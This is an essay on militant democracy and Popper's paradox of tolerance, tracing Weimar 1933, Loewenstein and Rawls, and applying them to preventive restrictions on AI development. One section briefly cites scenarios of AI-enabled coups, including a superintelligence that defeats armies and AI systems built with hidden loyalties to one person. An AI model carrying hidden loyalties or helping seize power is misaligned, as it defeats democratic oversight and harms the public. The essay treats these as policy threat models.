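# Militant democracy, the paradox of tolerance and the preventive control of AI

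## What does it mean to restrict freedom in order to protect it?

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the rights of people who would use those rights to abolish it, before they succeed. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, named the doctrine in 1937. The paradox of tolerance is a related claim by the philosopher Karl Popper that unlimited tolerance, extended even to the intolerant, leads to the disappearance of tolerance. Some readers treat this claim as the centre of Popper's work, but Mounk's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* notes that he made it in passing, in a footnote to the seventh chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945).

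Both men faced the problem that a party can win power legally and then abolish the rule of law. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question, whether a free society may forbid or restrict the building of a dangerous technology before it has done the damage people fear.

### Germany in 1933

President Paul von Hindenburg used his power under the constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, to appoint Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 4 February Hitler's cabinet used emergency powers to issue a decree that curbed the press and let the police ban political meetings and marches. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that this hindered campaigning for the election a month later. On 27 February the parliament building, the Reichstag, burned. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree "for the Protection of the People and the State". According to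 the museum's *Laws and Decrees*, it suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and let the government arrest opponents without charge and dissolve their organisations.

The Nazi party won 44 percent of the vote on 5 March, which gave it 288 of 647 seats, short of a majority. Hitler wanted a law allowing his cabinet to legislate without parliament. Because such a law altered the constitution, two-thirds of the deputies had to attend and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. According to EBSCO's *Enabling Act of 1933*, the Nazis removed 81 opponents by arresting Communist deputies or threatening to arrest them if they took their seats, and Hitler then courted the Catholic Centre Party. In exchange for its votes, the Centre received a promise that the regime would respect the integrity of the Church, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*.

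The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933 while the SA and the SS, the Nazi Party's armed branches, surrounded the building. The vote was 444 to 94, with only the Social Democrats opposed. Otto Wels, their chairman, said that criticism was wholesome and necessary, and that the people's representatives had never lost so much control of public affairs since Germany first had a Reichstag. The act's first article, as printed in Facing History's *Enabling Dictatorship*, let the cabinet enact national laws. The act was limited to four years, but the regime extended it in 1937, 1939 and 1943. It stayed in force until the Allies repealed it in September 1945, according to the history site Brief History.

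German History in Documents and Images calls the Enabling Act of 1933 a "pseudo-legal basis" for the dictatorship and describes the exclusion of the Communists as illegal. The exclusion did not decide the result, however. Two-thirds of all 647 seats is 432, so the 444 votes in favor would have sufficed even if every Communist had been present, as the Bundestag, today's German parliament, notes in its own account. The vote was still not free, because of the arrests, the censored press and the armed men outside.

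People draw two conflicting lessons from these eight weeks. One is that the republic should have disarmed its enemies while it still could. The other is that the republic was destroyed with powers intended to protect it. Any power a state holds for its own defence passes to whoever governs next. The February decree had protection in its title, and the government said that an emergency required it.

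The pattern has continued since the 1930s. In *Anti-democrats should be prevented from obtaining power*, an interview with the political theorist Benjamin Schupmann, the newsletter twentyfourtwo writes that most democratic backsliding since 2000 has come through elected governments and legal change rather than violence. Schupmann calls this process "democratic cannibalism".

### Open society, fundamental rights, emergency powers

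An open society, in Popper's sense, is one whose members can criticise and replace their rulers and institutions without violence. Popper cared less about who ought to rule than about how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much harm. Ignatieff, in *Rethinking Open Society*, connects this to Popper's work on science. Every theory is provisional and must give way when the facts contradict it, so nobody can claim to have the final truth, and it is useful to hear people who disagree. Courts, parliaments, newspapers and universities test claims in this way for a whole society, slowly and often badly. Ignatieff adds that Popper and his generation had little to say about how to design these institutions. They adopted the constitutional democracy of the countries that took them in.

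Fundamental rights, such as freedom of speech, association and research, are rights that a constitution or treaty protects against ordinary legislation. A parliament cannot remove them with a simple majority, but it can usually limit them for serious reasons. In many countries, independent courts decide whether those reasons are good enough. This power to examine and strike down acts of government or parliament is called judicial review.

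Emergency powers in a constitution let the executive act without parliament's ordinary consent, and sometimes suspend rights, for the length of a crisis. Their weakness is that somebody has to declare the crisis over. In Germany, the people who could have done so were the ones who benefited from it, and the Enabling Act of 1933, which was meant to last four years, stayed in force for twelve.

Punishing a past act differs from preventing a future one. To convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor has to show that they did a particular forbidden thing, and the accused can answer the evidence. Police who ban a march, or an official who refuses a permit, act instead on a forecast. If they are wrong, they have restricted someone who would have done no harm, and nobody can prove the mistake afterwards, because the march never took place.

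Prevention is still a normal part of law. No state lets a company open a nuclear power station without first meeting safety requirements, and a company that breaks a preventive rule may face an ordinary prosecution. Prevention is harder to justify when the forecast of harm is uncertain and the limit affects a fundamental right.

### Six measures

Preventive AI control means legal limits on building or releasing AI systems, imposed before the harm they are meant to prevent occurs. These limits vary widely. Much of the dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but the later measures below apply to far more than these companies.

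1. Outside audits and incident reports. Independent assessors examine a developer's models, and the developer must tell an authority about serious failures. It may still build what it likes. A draft resolution for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's human-rights organisation, points this way: Bergamini (2026), in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, asks states for risk and impact assessment throughout the life of an AI system. California went further on reports and made them compulsory for frontier developers in a law of 2025.

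2. A licence before training above a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies. The developer must satisfy a regulator first. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with colleagues, argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, published in late 2025, recalls their demand for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly".

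3. A pause or ban on training beyond a set capability. Bergamini's draft asks states to consider a moratorium on "super AI", meaning systems that surpass human abilities. Two philosophers, Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, want an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research.

4. A ban on publishing model weights or research. Weights are the numbers a system learns in training. Whoever has a copy can run the system, and the publisher cannot call it back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to outlaw the publication of research into more powerful AI techniques. Bergamini leans the other way and asks states to promote open-source development.

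5. Monitoring of chips and data centres. Authorities track the hardware that large training runs need. Researchers from universities, civil society and industry proposed a worldwide system of this kind in 2024. According to New Humanist, they warned in the same report that it could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

6. Monitoring of persons, with worldwide enforcement. Here authorities watch individuals who might build or spread a dangerous system, wherever they live. Open advocates are hard to find, and the idea appears mostly as an accusation: the investor Peter Thiel called the 2024 hardware proposal a blueprint for totalitarianism that could end in the monitoring of every keystroke. Enforcement across borders does have a defender in Yudkowsky, who has suggested that the United States consider airstrikes on rogue data centres if international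 regulation fails.

The order depends on what each measure takes away and from how many people. Audits take money and some secrecy from a handful of companies. A publication ban restricts the speech of any researcher, so it ranks above a training ban, even though the training ban may matter more commercially. The last measure affects everyone.

The steps are also less separate than a list suggests. A country can require audits on its own. A pause in one country may move the training to another, so a serious pause needs agreement from other countries and some way of checking hardware. Research can happen on small machines and in people's heads, so a ban on it would have to reach researchers as well, though Sterri and Skjelbred do not spell that out. According to Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?*, the financier George Soros thinks rules for AI would have to be "globally enforceable"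 because the incentives to cheat are so strong, and he considers that unattainable.

### Self-defence or coercion

Supporters who describe preventive limits on AI as self-defence usually begin with the power that advanced AI would give to whoever controls it. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, imagines a state agency that controls such a system and refuses to hand it over. The system could defeat any army the president sent, so democracy would continue only if whoever ran the system allowed it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes less exotic ways to seize power. A head of state could staff the military with AI systems loyal to one person, or a chief executive could build hidden loyalties into a product that everybody else uses. On this view, AI companies are already coercing people. The subtitle of Truthdig's *The Tyrannical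 Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses them of deploying dangerous technology "without the consent of the people". The political philosopher Seth Lazar and his co-author Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across most tasks, and they clearly consider the question open.

A democracy that defends itself against AI may be facing at least two threats, a machine that nobody controls and the people who control the machines. Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026) worry about the second in *The Open Future and Its Enemies*, a book whose title comes from Popper. They argue that an alliance of very rich companies and very powerful states could set up an "AI dictatorship" without any superintelligence, and they regard talk of a machine that soon decides to wipe out humanity as largely a diversion from that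 danger. So instead of a pause, they want legislation that binds the monopolists tightly and leaves smaller firms more room. Somebody persuaded by them has a reason to support audits and competition law, but no particular reason to support a ban on training.

Critics who speak of coercion focus on the powers the state would keep afterwards. New Humanist's essay argues that frightened democracies reach for emergency powers and that "panics fade, but laws linger". It calls for laws that are made in public, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It is otherwise favourable to the EU's AI Act but finds it weak on reversibility, because the Act provides for periodic reviews but has no expiry clause. An older objection concerns knowledge. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), written against an early plan for regulating frontier models, calls for openness and broad consultation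 so that the response can change as people learn more. That is close to Popper's own reason for valuing criticism. The general complaint against militant democracy also applies here. As Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, puts it, a state with the power to suppress dangerous groups can turn that power on legitimate opposition.

Some of the proposals support the critics' case. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that campaigners for a ban might at first let automation destroy jobs quickly, or even help it along, so that angry workers demand a ban. They concede that the plan could provoke an authoritarian backlash and would undermine itself if the public learned of it, and they leave open whether campaigners could coordinate it in secret. A policy that depends on voters not knowing its purpose fits badly with an open society, however well it might prevent extinction.

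The underlying disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance that superintelligence, once achieved, would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the danger below that of an asteroid strike. Someone who believes the first figure will think a mistaken ban does little lasting harm, since parliament can repeal it, while a mistaken permission could be irreversible. Someone who believes the second will worry that the powers used to enforce a ban could also be used to sideline parliament, as emergency powers were in Germany in 1933, leaving no one able to repeal it.

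### Who connects militant democracy with AI

Few authors apply militant democracy to AI by name. The clearest case is Simon's 2022 conference paper, *Old Ghosts in the Age of AI*. She argues that technology which interferes with the democratic process threatens democracy in a way that parallels totalitarian movements, and that the 1930s question of how undemocratic a democracy may become in its own defence was never answered. But much of her concern is opposite to the one behind the six measures, because she fears governments that use AI to watch their citizens in the name of security. She asks whether this is a form of militant democracy.

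Other works address the subject indirectly. Ukrow's *Wehrhafte Demokratie 4.0* (the German term means a democracy able to defend itself) applies the doctrine to the excesses of social media. *Can AI Save Democracy?* treats AI, like militant democracy, as a possible way to rescue a democracy in trouble. Pfeffer and colleagues take their title from Popper but base their call for regulation on the precautionary principle in European law and on a duty of responsibility towards the future.

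None of these shows that if a democracy may disarm a party that means to abolish it, it may also stop a company from training a model. That conclusion needs a further premise, because the company may have no hostile aim and may sincerely believe that it is protecting democracy. Any link between Loewenstein or the court cases on party bans and one of the six measures is therefore an inference unless a named author draws it.

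## What does Popper's paradox of tolerance permit?

Popper set out the paradox of tolerance in six sentences of note 4 to chapter 7 of the first volume of *The Open Society And Its Enemies*. An Austrian of Jewish origin, he wrote the book in New Zealand, where he had moved from Vienna in 1937 for a university post, and he called it his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The chapter is about leadership, and the rest of the note is about Plato. Many people who quote the note skip the chapter, so they can mistake a short reply to Plato for a general licence to silence people.

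### Why Popper stopped asking who should rule

Plato's central political question was who should rule, and Popper thought it had confused political philosophy ever since. Answers such as the best, the wisest or the people settle very little, because nobody would propose rule by the worst. Even Plato's admirers concede that rulers are not always good or wise, and Popper thought that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and had often been below it. He wanted political thought to prepare for bad leaders while hoping for good ones, so he asked instead how institutions can limit the damage that bad rulers do.

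The old question also rests on what Popper called the theory of sovereignty, the assumption that whoever holds power holds it unchecked. If that were true, only the choice of ruler would matter. But even a tyrant has to make concessions to keep the secret police and hangmen he depends on. Since power always has some limits, citizens can try to add more by balancing one power against another. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) finds the same concern in the book's second volume, where Popper treats "the control of the controller" as the most fundamental problem of politics. That concern applies to the paradox of tolerance too, because a state that suppresses an intolerant movement is a controller.

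### Plato's paradoxes of freedom and democracy

Note 4 begins with passages from the *Republic* in which Plato traces tyranny back to democracy. People with too much liberty stop respecting any law, written or unwritten, and end up wanting a tyrant. They raise up one man as their champion, and tyranny grows from there. Popper draws two paradoxes from these passages. The paradox of freedom is that a complete absence of restraint leads to great restraint, because it leaves "the bully free to enslave the meek". The paradox of democracy is that a majority may decide that a tyrant should rule. Popper credits the philosopher Leonard Nelson with first suggesting that majority rule can contradict itself in this way.

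Suppose a democrat's ultimate principle is that the majority should rule, and the majority votes for a dictator. By his principle, he must resist because the dictator will end majority rule, but he must also obey because the majority has decided. Popper says that this contradiction must paralyse him. Plato's alternative, rule by the wise, fails in the same way, because the wisest man may conclude that the best man should rule instead, and the best man may hand the decision to the majority. The rule of law is also vulnerable. Popper cites a remark by the early Greek philosopher Heraclitus that the law, too, can demand obedience to one man's will, and the Enabling Act of 1933 came close to being such a law.

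Popper avoids having to accept a majority's choice of a tyrant by basing democracy on a decision to avoid and resist tyranny, with elections as a tool for doing so. He calls a government a democracy if the ruled can dismiss it without bloodshed, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by revolution, if at all. Popper's democrat accepts majority decisions to keep the institutions working, but he need not think them right and remains free to campaign against them. If a majority one day destroys the institutions, he learns that no protection against tyranny is foolproof, but he has no duty to obey the tyrant.

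### The six sentences

The paradox of tolerance has the same form as the other two, in which a good principle destroys itself when applied without limit. Popper states the paradox in the first of the six sentences and gives the reason in the second. If tolerant people extend unlimited tolerance to the intolerant, and are "not prepared to defend" their society against an "onslaught", the intolerant will destroy them, and tolerance with them. He is describing an attack on a society that will not resist, and does not claim that a society collapses merely because it contains intolerant people.

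In the third sentence, Popper says he does not mean that a society should always suppress the "utterance of intolerant philosophies". Suppression would be "most unwise" as long as rational argument can counter them and public opinion can keep them in check. Here he calls such suppression imprudent rather than a violation of anyone's rights, which is a weaker objection than a defender of free speech might want.

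Popper claims a right to suppress intolerant philosophies "if necessary even by force", because their followers may be unwilling to engage in rational argument and may begin by denouncing all argument. Leaders may forbid their followers to listen and teach them to answer arguments with "fists or pistols". He concludes that tolerant people should claim, in the name of tolerance, a right not to tolerate the intolerant. In his view, a movement that preaches intolerance places itself outside the law, and the law should treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, like incitement to murder, kidnapping or a revival of the slave trade.

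Popper makes two judgments that readers often conflate, one about prudence and one about entitlement. Suppressing an intolerant movement is unwise while argument and public opinion can keep it in check, whatever a society is entitled to do. A society may use force against a movement that refuses argument and turns to force. Popper wants people to claim this right in advance, because it "may easily turn out" that a movement will not argue, so that a government under attack does not have to improvise its legal powers. But the movement's conduct is what justifies using the right.

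His last sentence is the hardest to reconcile with that reading, because preaching is speech. In Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, the classicist James Kierstead and Brian Boyd, who is writing a biography of Popper, point out that murder, kidnapping and slavery are grave forms of violence. They conclude that Popper wanted to criminalise incitement to violence and would not have banned speech for being offensive or hurtful. His later lectures and letters mostly support them. In a 1963 lecture in Delhi, he told of an Indian community that died out because it held all life holy, including that of tigers, which did not reciprocate. In a 1981 essay, "On Toleration", he wrote that intolerant groups should be free to publish their theories as rational proposals, and that the duty to tolerate a minority ends when it "begins to act violently".

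Still, in the same essay Popper called it mistaken and dangerous to suppose that people must tolerate anything short of an act of violence. He wrote that they must not tolerate even the threat of intolerance once the threat is getting serious. Open Inquiry takes this to mean a credible threat of violence, which is plausible. Much then depends on how serious the threat must be, and so on imminence, meaning how near a danger must be before the law allows the state to act.

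### A government that tolerates everyone who reciprocates

Popper ends note 4 by saying that all these paradoxes are easy to avoid if people frame their political demands properly. He says they should demand a government that rules by the principles of "equalitarianism and protectionism", tolerates everyone who is prepared to reciprocate, and is controlled by the public and accountable to it. Equalitarianism rejects the idea that some people have a natural privilege over others. Protectionism is the view, which Popper traces to the Greek sophist Lycophron, that the state exists to protect its citizens from injustice, above all the weak from the strong. He adds that some form of majority vote, together with institutions that keep the public well informed, is the best means of controlling such a government, though not an infallible one.

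The paradox disappears when a society offers tolerance only in return for tolerance. The society can then defend itself against a group that rejects this condition without breaking its promise, which it could not do if it had promised everyone unconditional tolerance. Public control of the government is just as important, because without it the government could declare its critics intolerant and stop tolerating them.

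Popper developed this in chapter 19, in the second volume, where he argues with Marxists about revolution and lists seven rules for democratic politics. He says that a majority can rule tyrannically, so the powers of rulers need limits. A consistent democratic constitution should exclude only changes to the legal system that would endanger its democratic character. The full protection owed to minorities should not extend to people who break the law, and least of all to those who incite others to overthrow democracy by violence. Anyone who designs institutions to safeguard democracy must assume that anti-democratic tendencies may be latent among the rulers as well as among the ruled. Popper also defends violent resistance to an attack on a democratic constitution, especially when the attack comes from the government in power.

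The ban on this single change protects what some theorists call self-correction, a democracy's ability to reverse its own decisions. Voters can adopt a bad tax and repeal it later, but they cannot vote to restore elections after they have abolished them. In *From the archives*, an essay for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) noted that constitutions requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters vote for an amendment still provide for the end of democracy and only make it harder. He thought no majority, however large, should have the power to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government. By that standard, the Reichstag had no right to pass the Enabling Act, even if every deputy had voted freely. Somebody must judge which changes the rule forbids, and in several countries constitutional courts later took on that work, along with party bans.

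Popper's warning about rulers also affects how one should read note 4, which does not restrict "the intolerant" to extremists outside government. A minister who closes a newspaper in the name of tolerance may be the one who has stopped reciprocating tolerance.

Cornelissen doubts that Popper's open society is as open as he intended. Popper writes as though an emergency compels a group of friends to unite against enemies, and Cornelissen thinks this restricts the free discussion he is defending. Cornelissen also argues that Popper separates facts from decisions so strictly that he cannot give rational grounds for choosing an open society. This objection has some force, because Popper can tell an intolerant movement that it has broken the terms of reciprocity, but a movement that never accepted those terms will not care. The objection is weaker against the limits on government, since a government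 that claims to defend an open society has accepted the terms.

### The censorship reading

Most people now know the paradox from a cartoon that circulates on social media. The cartoon paraphrases most of Popper's paragraph but leaves out the third and fourth sentences, which contain both of his conditions. Without them, the paradox becomes a rule that any movement which preaches intolerance belongs outside the law. According to Mounk, German writers have invoked the paradox to call for outlawing the Alternative for Germany, a populist party, while a columnist in Britain has applied it to fundamentalist Islam. Almost anybody can use the shortened form, because each user decides who counts as intolerant.

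Mounk rejects both this reading of Popper and the policy. He distinguishes the violently intolerant, who attack people or plan coups, from the non-violently intolerant, who hold or express hostile views about other groups. He argues that a democracy has to enforce its laws against violence or they become meaningless, but that if it jails people for their beliefs, it gives up part of what it set out to protect. Mounk adds that prejudice has declined in many democracies that allow fairly free debate. Fifty years ago, he writes, a large majority of Americans thought interracial marriage deeply immoral, and today a large majority find it unobjectionable. He also disputes the usual lesson from the Weimar Republic. Officials repeatedly banned Nazi newspapers, while sympathetic judges refused to stop the SA from violently silencing its critics.

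Mounk is right that the shortened version distorts Popper, but he overstates how little Popper returned to the subject, as the 1963 lecture and the 1981 essay show. Popper did agree that people made too much of the note. In 1978 he told an editor at his publisher that it was incidental and not his main statement about tolerance. Mounk's evidence from the United States comes from a democracy that survived, so it cannot show that open debate always defeats intolerance. The Weimar evidence is more useful because it suggests that press bans were a poor remedy and that the republic failed to stop violence, the task Popper cared about most.

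### Marcuse and Rawls

Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher admired by the student left of the 1960s, wanted to withdraw far more tolerance than Popper did. *Repressive Tolerance* (Marcuse, 1965) argues that treating all opinions equally in rich democracies protects the people who already hold power, because concentrated media have shaped the audience before any formally open debate begins. Marcuse therefore called for "intolerance against movements from the Right" and toleration of movements from the Left, in discussion and propaganda as well as in deeds. He would have denied freedom of speech and assembly to groups that promote armament, chauvinism or racial and religious discrimination, and to groups that oppose the extension of social security or medical care. He also called for intolerance of scientific research that served deadly "deterrents".

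Marcuse justified withdrawing tolerance by appealing to an emergency. If democracies had withdrawn it when the future Nazi leaders began to campaign, he wrote, mankind would have had a chance of avoiding Auschwitz and a world war. He conceded that suspending rights so drastically is justified only when the whole of society is in extreme danger, but he believed that society was now always in such danger, since a technical error or a miscalculation could set off a catastrophe at any moment. If the emergency is permanent, Popper's conditions no longer limit suppression, because nobody has to show that argument has failed against a particular group or that the group has turned to force.

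Marcuse thought that everyone who had learned to think rationally and autonomously was qualified to draw the line between liberating and repressive ideas. In an indoctrinated society he expected this to be a small number of people, not necessarily the elected ones. This brings back the question of who should rule in the form Popper distrusted most, with a few wise people in charge and no institution able to dismiss them. Marcuse saw part of the difficulty, admitting that no existing authority would carry out his policy and, in a 1968 postscript, that the policy presupposed the goal it was meant to achieve. His complaint about the media is harder to dismiss, because public opinion can only check an intolerant movement if people hear the arguments against it.

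In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argues that an intolerant sect may not complain when others refuse to tolerate it, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. Popper, in his 1963 lecture, concluded from the sect's failure to reciprocate that the tolerant have no obligation to tolerate it. Rawls rejects that inference because other citizens can still object to the injustice, and just people should follow the principles of justice whether or not the unjust have standing to complain. They may restrict the sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

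Under Rawls's rule, an intolerant sect's failure to reciprocate tolerance is never enough by itself to justify restricting its freedom. He also expected that members of such a sect who live under a just constitution and benefit from it would tend to become attached to it. He admitted that a sect might be too strong, or grow too fast, for this to happen, and that philosophy alone could not resolve the resulting dilemma.

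In one respect Rawls permits more restriction than Popper, because his test requires danger but not violence. A peaceful party that was about to win power and abolish liberty might therefore meet it. Popper's first defence against such a party is the constitution, which should make it impossible to abolish liberty. In 1981 he added that people must not submit to a party that conspires to abolish democracy, even if it has won a majority. He had the Nazis in mind, and wrongly believed that they had come to power by a majority vote.

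### What a Popperian must show

Popper never wrote a checklist for restricting people or groups, but we can assemble one from note 4, the rules in chapter 19, and a note to chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* where he asks when a good end justifies bad means. Under it, anyone proposing a restriction would have to show five things.

1. The target rejects reciprocity. It claims tolerance for itself and would deny it to others by force. Offensive opinions do not meet this test, and it is doubtful whether a risky business does.
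2. The target uses violence, incites it or seriously threatens it. The evidence has to concern what this target does, since other people with similar views may be harmless.
3. Argument and public opinion can no longer contain the target. If they still can, restriction is unwise even where the law would allow it.
4. The restriction will work, and no milder one would do. Popper observes that the harm done by bad means is usually more certain than the good they are supposed to bring, so people should distrust their own theories of cause and effect. They should also count what the means leave behind, as when a weapon built to win a war causes new trouble after the victory. The same caution led him to prefer limited reforms, which he called piecemeal social engineering.
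5. The public can still criticise and dismiss whoever imposes the restriction. A measure that makes a government harder to remove fails this test, however dangerous the target is.

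## What did Loewenstein ask democracies to do, and how did it turn out?

Popper defended a right to act against intolerant movements but drafted no laws, while Loewenstein had already studied the laws that democracies were passing. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), Loewenstein argued that democracies had to restrict some rights to survive fascism. Two months later, in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), he surveyed what eleven European democracies had enacted and judged how well it was working. He wrote before the outcome was known, so we can compare his verdicts with what happened next.

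### Fascism as a technique

By 1937, fascist groups existed in every country that still had constitutional government. Loewenstein found that none of the usual explanations covered all the cases. Belgium, France and the Scandinavian countries had no frustrated national ambitions. France and Belgium had long experience of self-government. The depression was receding. Business owners had backed fascists in Germany and Italy as protection against socialism, but he thought they had since found a totalitarian state worse for them than a democracy.

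That left two possibilities. Fascism might be a change in the spirit of the age, like the liberalism that had swept away absolute monarchy, and then resistance would only make the final defeat worse. Or it might be a technique for gaining and holding power, with ideas added afterwards to support it. Loewenstein chose the second. Italian fascists had marched on Rome before they had a programme, and General Franco was fighting for control of Spain without one. Fascist promises were vague and became specific only when they named enemies, such as Jews, freemasons or bankers. These movements were good at stirring up emotion through repetition, exaggeration and the sight of disciplined men in uniform.

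Loewenstein argued that the fascist technique worked only because democracies supplied the means. After several failed coups, fascists took care to stay within the law. They used free speech and free assembly to discredit governments, and seats in parliament to paralyse them. The stewards who kept order at party meetings grew into a private army whose members were more loyal to the party than to the state. He thought German judges and ministers had been so attached to formal equality that they let a party use rules it meant to abolish.

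Democracies could not reply with emotional propaganda of their own, because constitutional government appeals to reason and people took their liberty for granted. Alliances between democratic parties helped in some countries, but many middle-class voters distrusted any alliance that included communists. So Loewenstein put his hopes in legislation. Because fascists everywhere copied the same methods, lawmakers could identify each one and pass a law to block it.

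Such laws restrict fundamental rights, and he defended the restrictions by comparing the fight against fascism to war. He argued that democracies had come through the First World War better than autocracies by temporarily adopting autocratic methods, and that few people had objected. In his view, fascism had now declared war on democracy from within, so governments could suspend rights temporarily to preserve them, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". The comparison is weak on duration, because a struggle against a domestic movement does not end with a surrender or a treaty, as wars between states usually do.

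Loewenstein also considered the objection that laws cannot suppress an idea. Liberalism outlived the monarchs who tried to crush it after 1815. Germany outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats came back. The Russian communists, once illegal, now ruled Russia. He accepted all of this but replied that it did not apply to fascism, because he saw fascism as only a technique. No evidence, he argued, showed that a technique was irresistible once people recognised and fought it.

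This answer depends on the claim that fascism had no ideas, which later events have weakened. The Nazi regime kept murdering Jews while it was losing the war, which is hard to explain as a way of holding power. The answer also does not cover communism. Loewenstein called socialism perhaps the strongest idea since 1789, yet he approved of laws that suppressed communist parties as well as fascist ones. By his own reasoning, those laws could only slow communism down.

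### The fourteen kinds of law

Loewenstein sorted the new legislation under fourteen headings, which fall into a few larger groups.

Some of the new laws addressed the stage before an armed uprising. Every country already had laws against treason and rebellion, and Loewenstein thought any determined government with a loyal army could defeat an uprising itself. Most democracies banned political uniforms, and many banned private armies, even to guard speakers or keep order at meetings. Belgium, France and Britain also outlawed unauthorised military training, since men can drill without uniforms. Other laws tightened controls on making, transporting, possessing and using weapons. He doubted that these would work well, because large quantities of arms had already changed hands through smuggling and secret storage. But he thought vigilant police could at least prevent any "large-scale accumulation"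 in private hands.

Loewenstein considered the party ban the most comprehensive and effective measure. Legislators usually avoided naming a party and banned "subversive" organisations in general. A ban typically covered loose movements as well as registered parties, made it a crime to refound the organisation, and in some countries let the state confiscate its property. He admitted that banned parties came back. Czechoslovakia's German Nazis returned as the Sudeten German Party, and a dissolved French league, the Croix de Feu, became the French Social Party. He thought a ban still achieved a good deal if the state also kept the successor from forming a militia.

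Related laws kept extremists from exploiting parliament. The Belgian fascist leader Léon Degrelle made one of his deputies and that deputy's substitutes resign, purely to force a by-election in which he could campaign. Parliament then forbade such by-elections. The Netherlands was amending its constitution so that elected bodies could exclude members of parties that advocated changing the form of government by unlawful means.

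Loewenstein called limits on speech and the press perhaps the thorniest problem. Democracies had passed laws against inciting hatred of religious or political groups, disrupting meetings, praising political criminals, spreading false rumours, and insulting the state, its leaders or its symbols. A French bill would have made speakers pay damages for malicious attacks on public figures, even if what they said was true. He conceded that slander was very hard to tell apart from legitimate criticism, and that courts had to answer a political question on legal grounds. But he judged that the laws worked, and he blamed the fallen democracies for having been too lenient. He went well beyond Popper here, since some of these laws punished people for ridiculing a government.

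The remaining laws concerned the loyalty of the state's staff and interference from abroad. Several countries restricted the political activity of soldiers and officials. Loewenstein noticed that the rules for soldiers were aimed at communism, although army officers were more likely to sympathise with fascists. Other laws limited foreign speakers, newspapers and party branches. He thought governments could do nothing about foreign radio and little about secret foreign money.

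He also wanted every democracy at war with fascism to have a specially trained political police to discover, supervise and repress movements hostile to the constitution. He proposed no body to oversee them. The Scandinavian countries and Switzerland had set up such police departments, and he said openly that they were following the dictatorships' example. Some states also made it an offence not to report subversive activity.

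### Who decides what is subversive

Most of these laws did not define a subversive party. The government decided which parties were subversive, and in some countries a party could appeal to a high court. "Guilt by association" was generally enough, so the state could punish a member without proving that he knew of the organisation's aims. Loewenstein reported both features without objecting.

Loewenstein did object to some laws, including a bill the Swiss government proposed in December 1936. The bill named the Communist Party as dangerous to the state and allowed severe punishment even for reasoned criticism of the army. He called it wholly unjustified to single out one party and said the bill went far beyond protecting the government against subversion. He therefore expected such laws to treat all extremists alike and to stay close to their purpose, though he stated neither requirement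 as a rule.

Loewenstein's model was the law Czechoslovakia passed in October 1933. The government could suspend or dissolve any party whose activity it considered likely to endanger the republic's unity, democratic form or safety. Members lost their seats and could not hold public office, and the police could watch them and their sympathisers. But the Supreme Administrative Tribunal had the final say on whether an order against a party was legal, which Loewenstein praised as conforming to the rule of law.

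Loewenstein wanted a court to check whether the government had applied the law properly to a particular party, but he was content for nobody to check whether the constitution allowed the law. Czechoslovak governments of the 1930s ruled increasingly by decree under sweeping enabling laws, though parliament kept ultimate control. Loewenstein admitted that this practice was open to grave constitutional objections, but he praised the courts for not taking those objections to the constitutional tribunal. He also noted without criticism that a judge convicted of anti-democratic activity could face compulsory transfer.

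### Finland, Czechoslovakia and Austria

Finland had faced threats from both the left and the right. In 1930, a nationalist mass movement, the Lapua movement, intimidated the communists, and parliament passed laws that restricted speech and association and kept subversive parties out of elected bodies. When members of the movement later rebelled against the government, President Svinhufvud used the same laws against them, and the rebellion collapsed in March 1932. Parliament then banned party armies and political uniforms. It let a fascist party compete in elections, and Loewenstein reported that without its military trappings, this party became one small party among others. In February 1937, Kyösti Kallio, the leader of the Agrarian party, succeeded Svinhufvud as president.

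Loewenstein concluded that Finland had become a genuine democracy, and later events supported his view. The country kept its parliament through two wars with the Soviet Union, while most of continental Europe fell under dictatorship or occupation. But its success does not show that every restriction was necessary. Parliament passed the first laws under illegal pressure from the movement that later rebelled, and the communists who lost their rights in 1930 did not regain them when the emergency ended.

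Czechoslovakia was Loewenstein's best example of a democracy that defended itself. In 1935 the Sudeten German Party won almost seventy percent of the country's German voters and more votes than any other party, but under threat of the 1933 law it obeyed the rules and formed no army. Parliament added a much harsher defence law in 1936 that allowed martial law in peacetime. Loewenstein thought that only a rebellion with foreign support could now overturn the government. The threat did come from abroad. In September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the German-speaking border districts, and in March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Party bans could not stop a stronger neighbour, and they had not won the loyalty of the German minority either, as he acknowledged.

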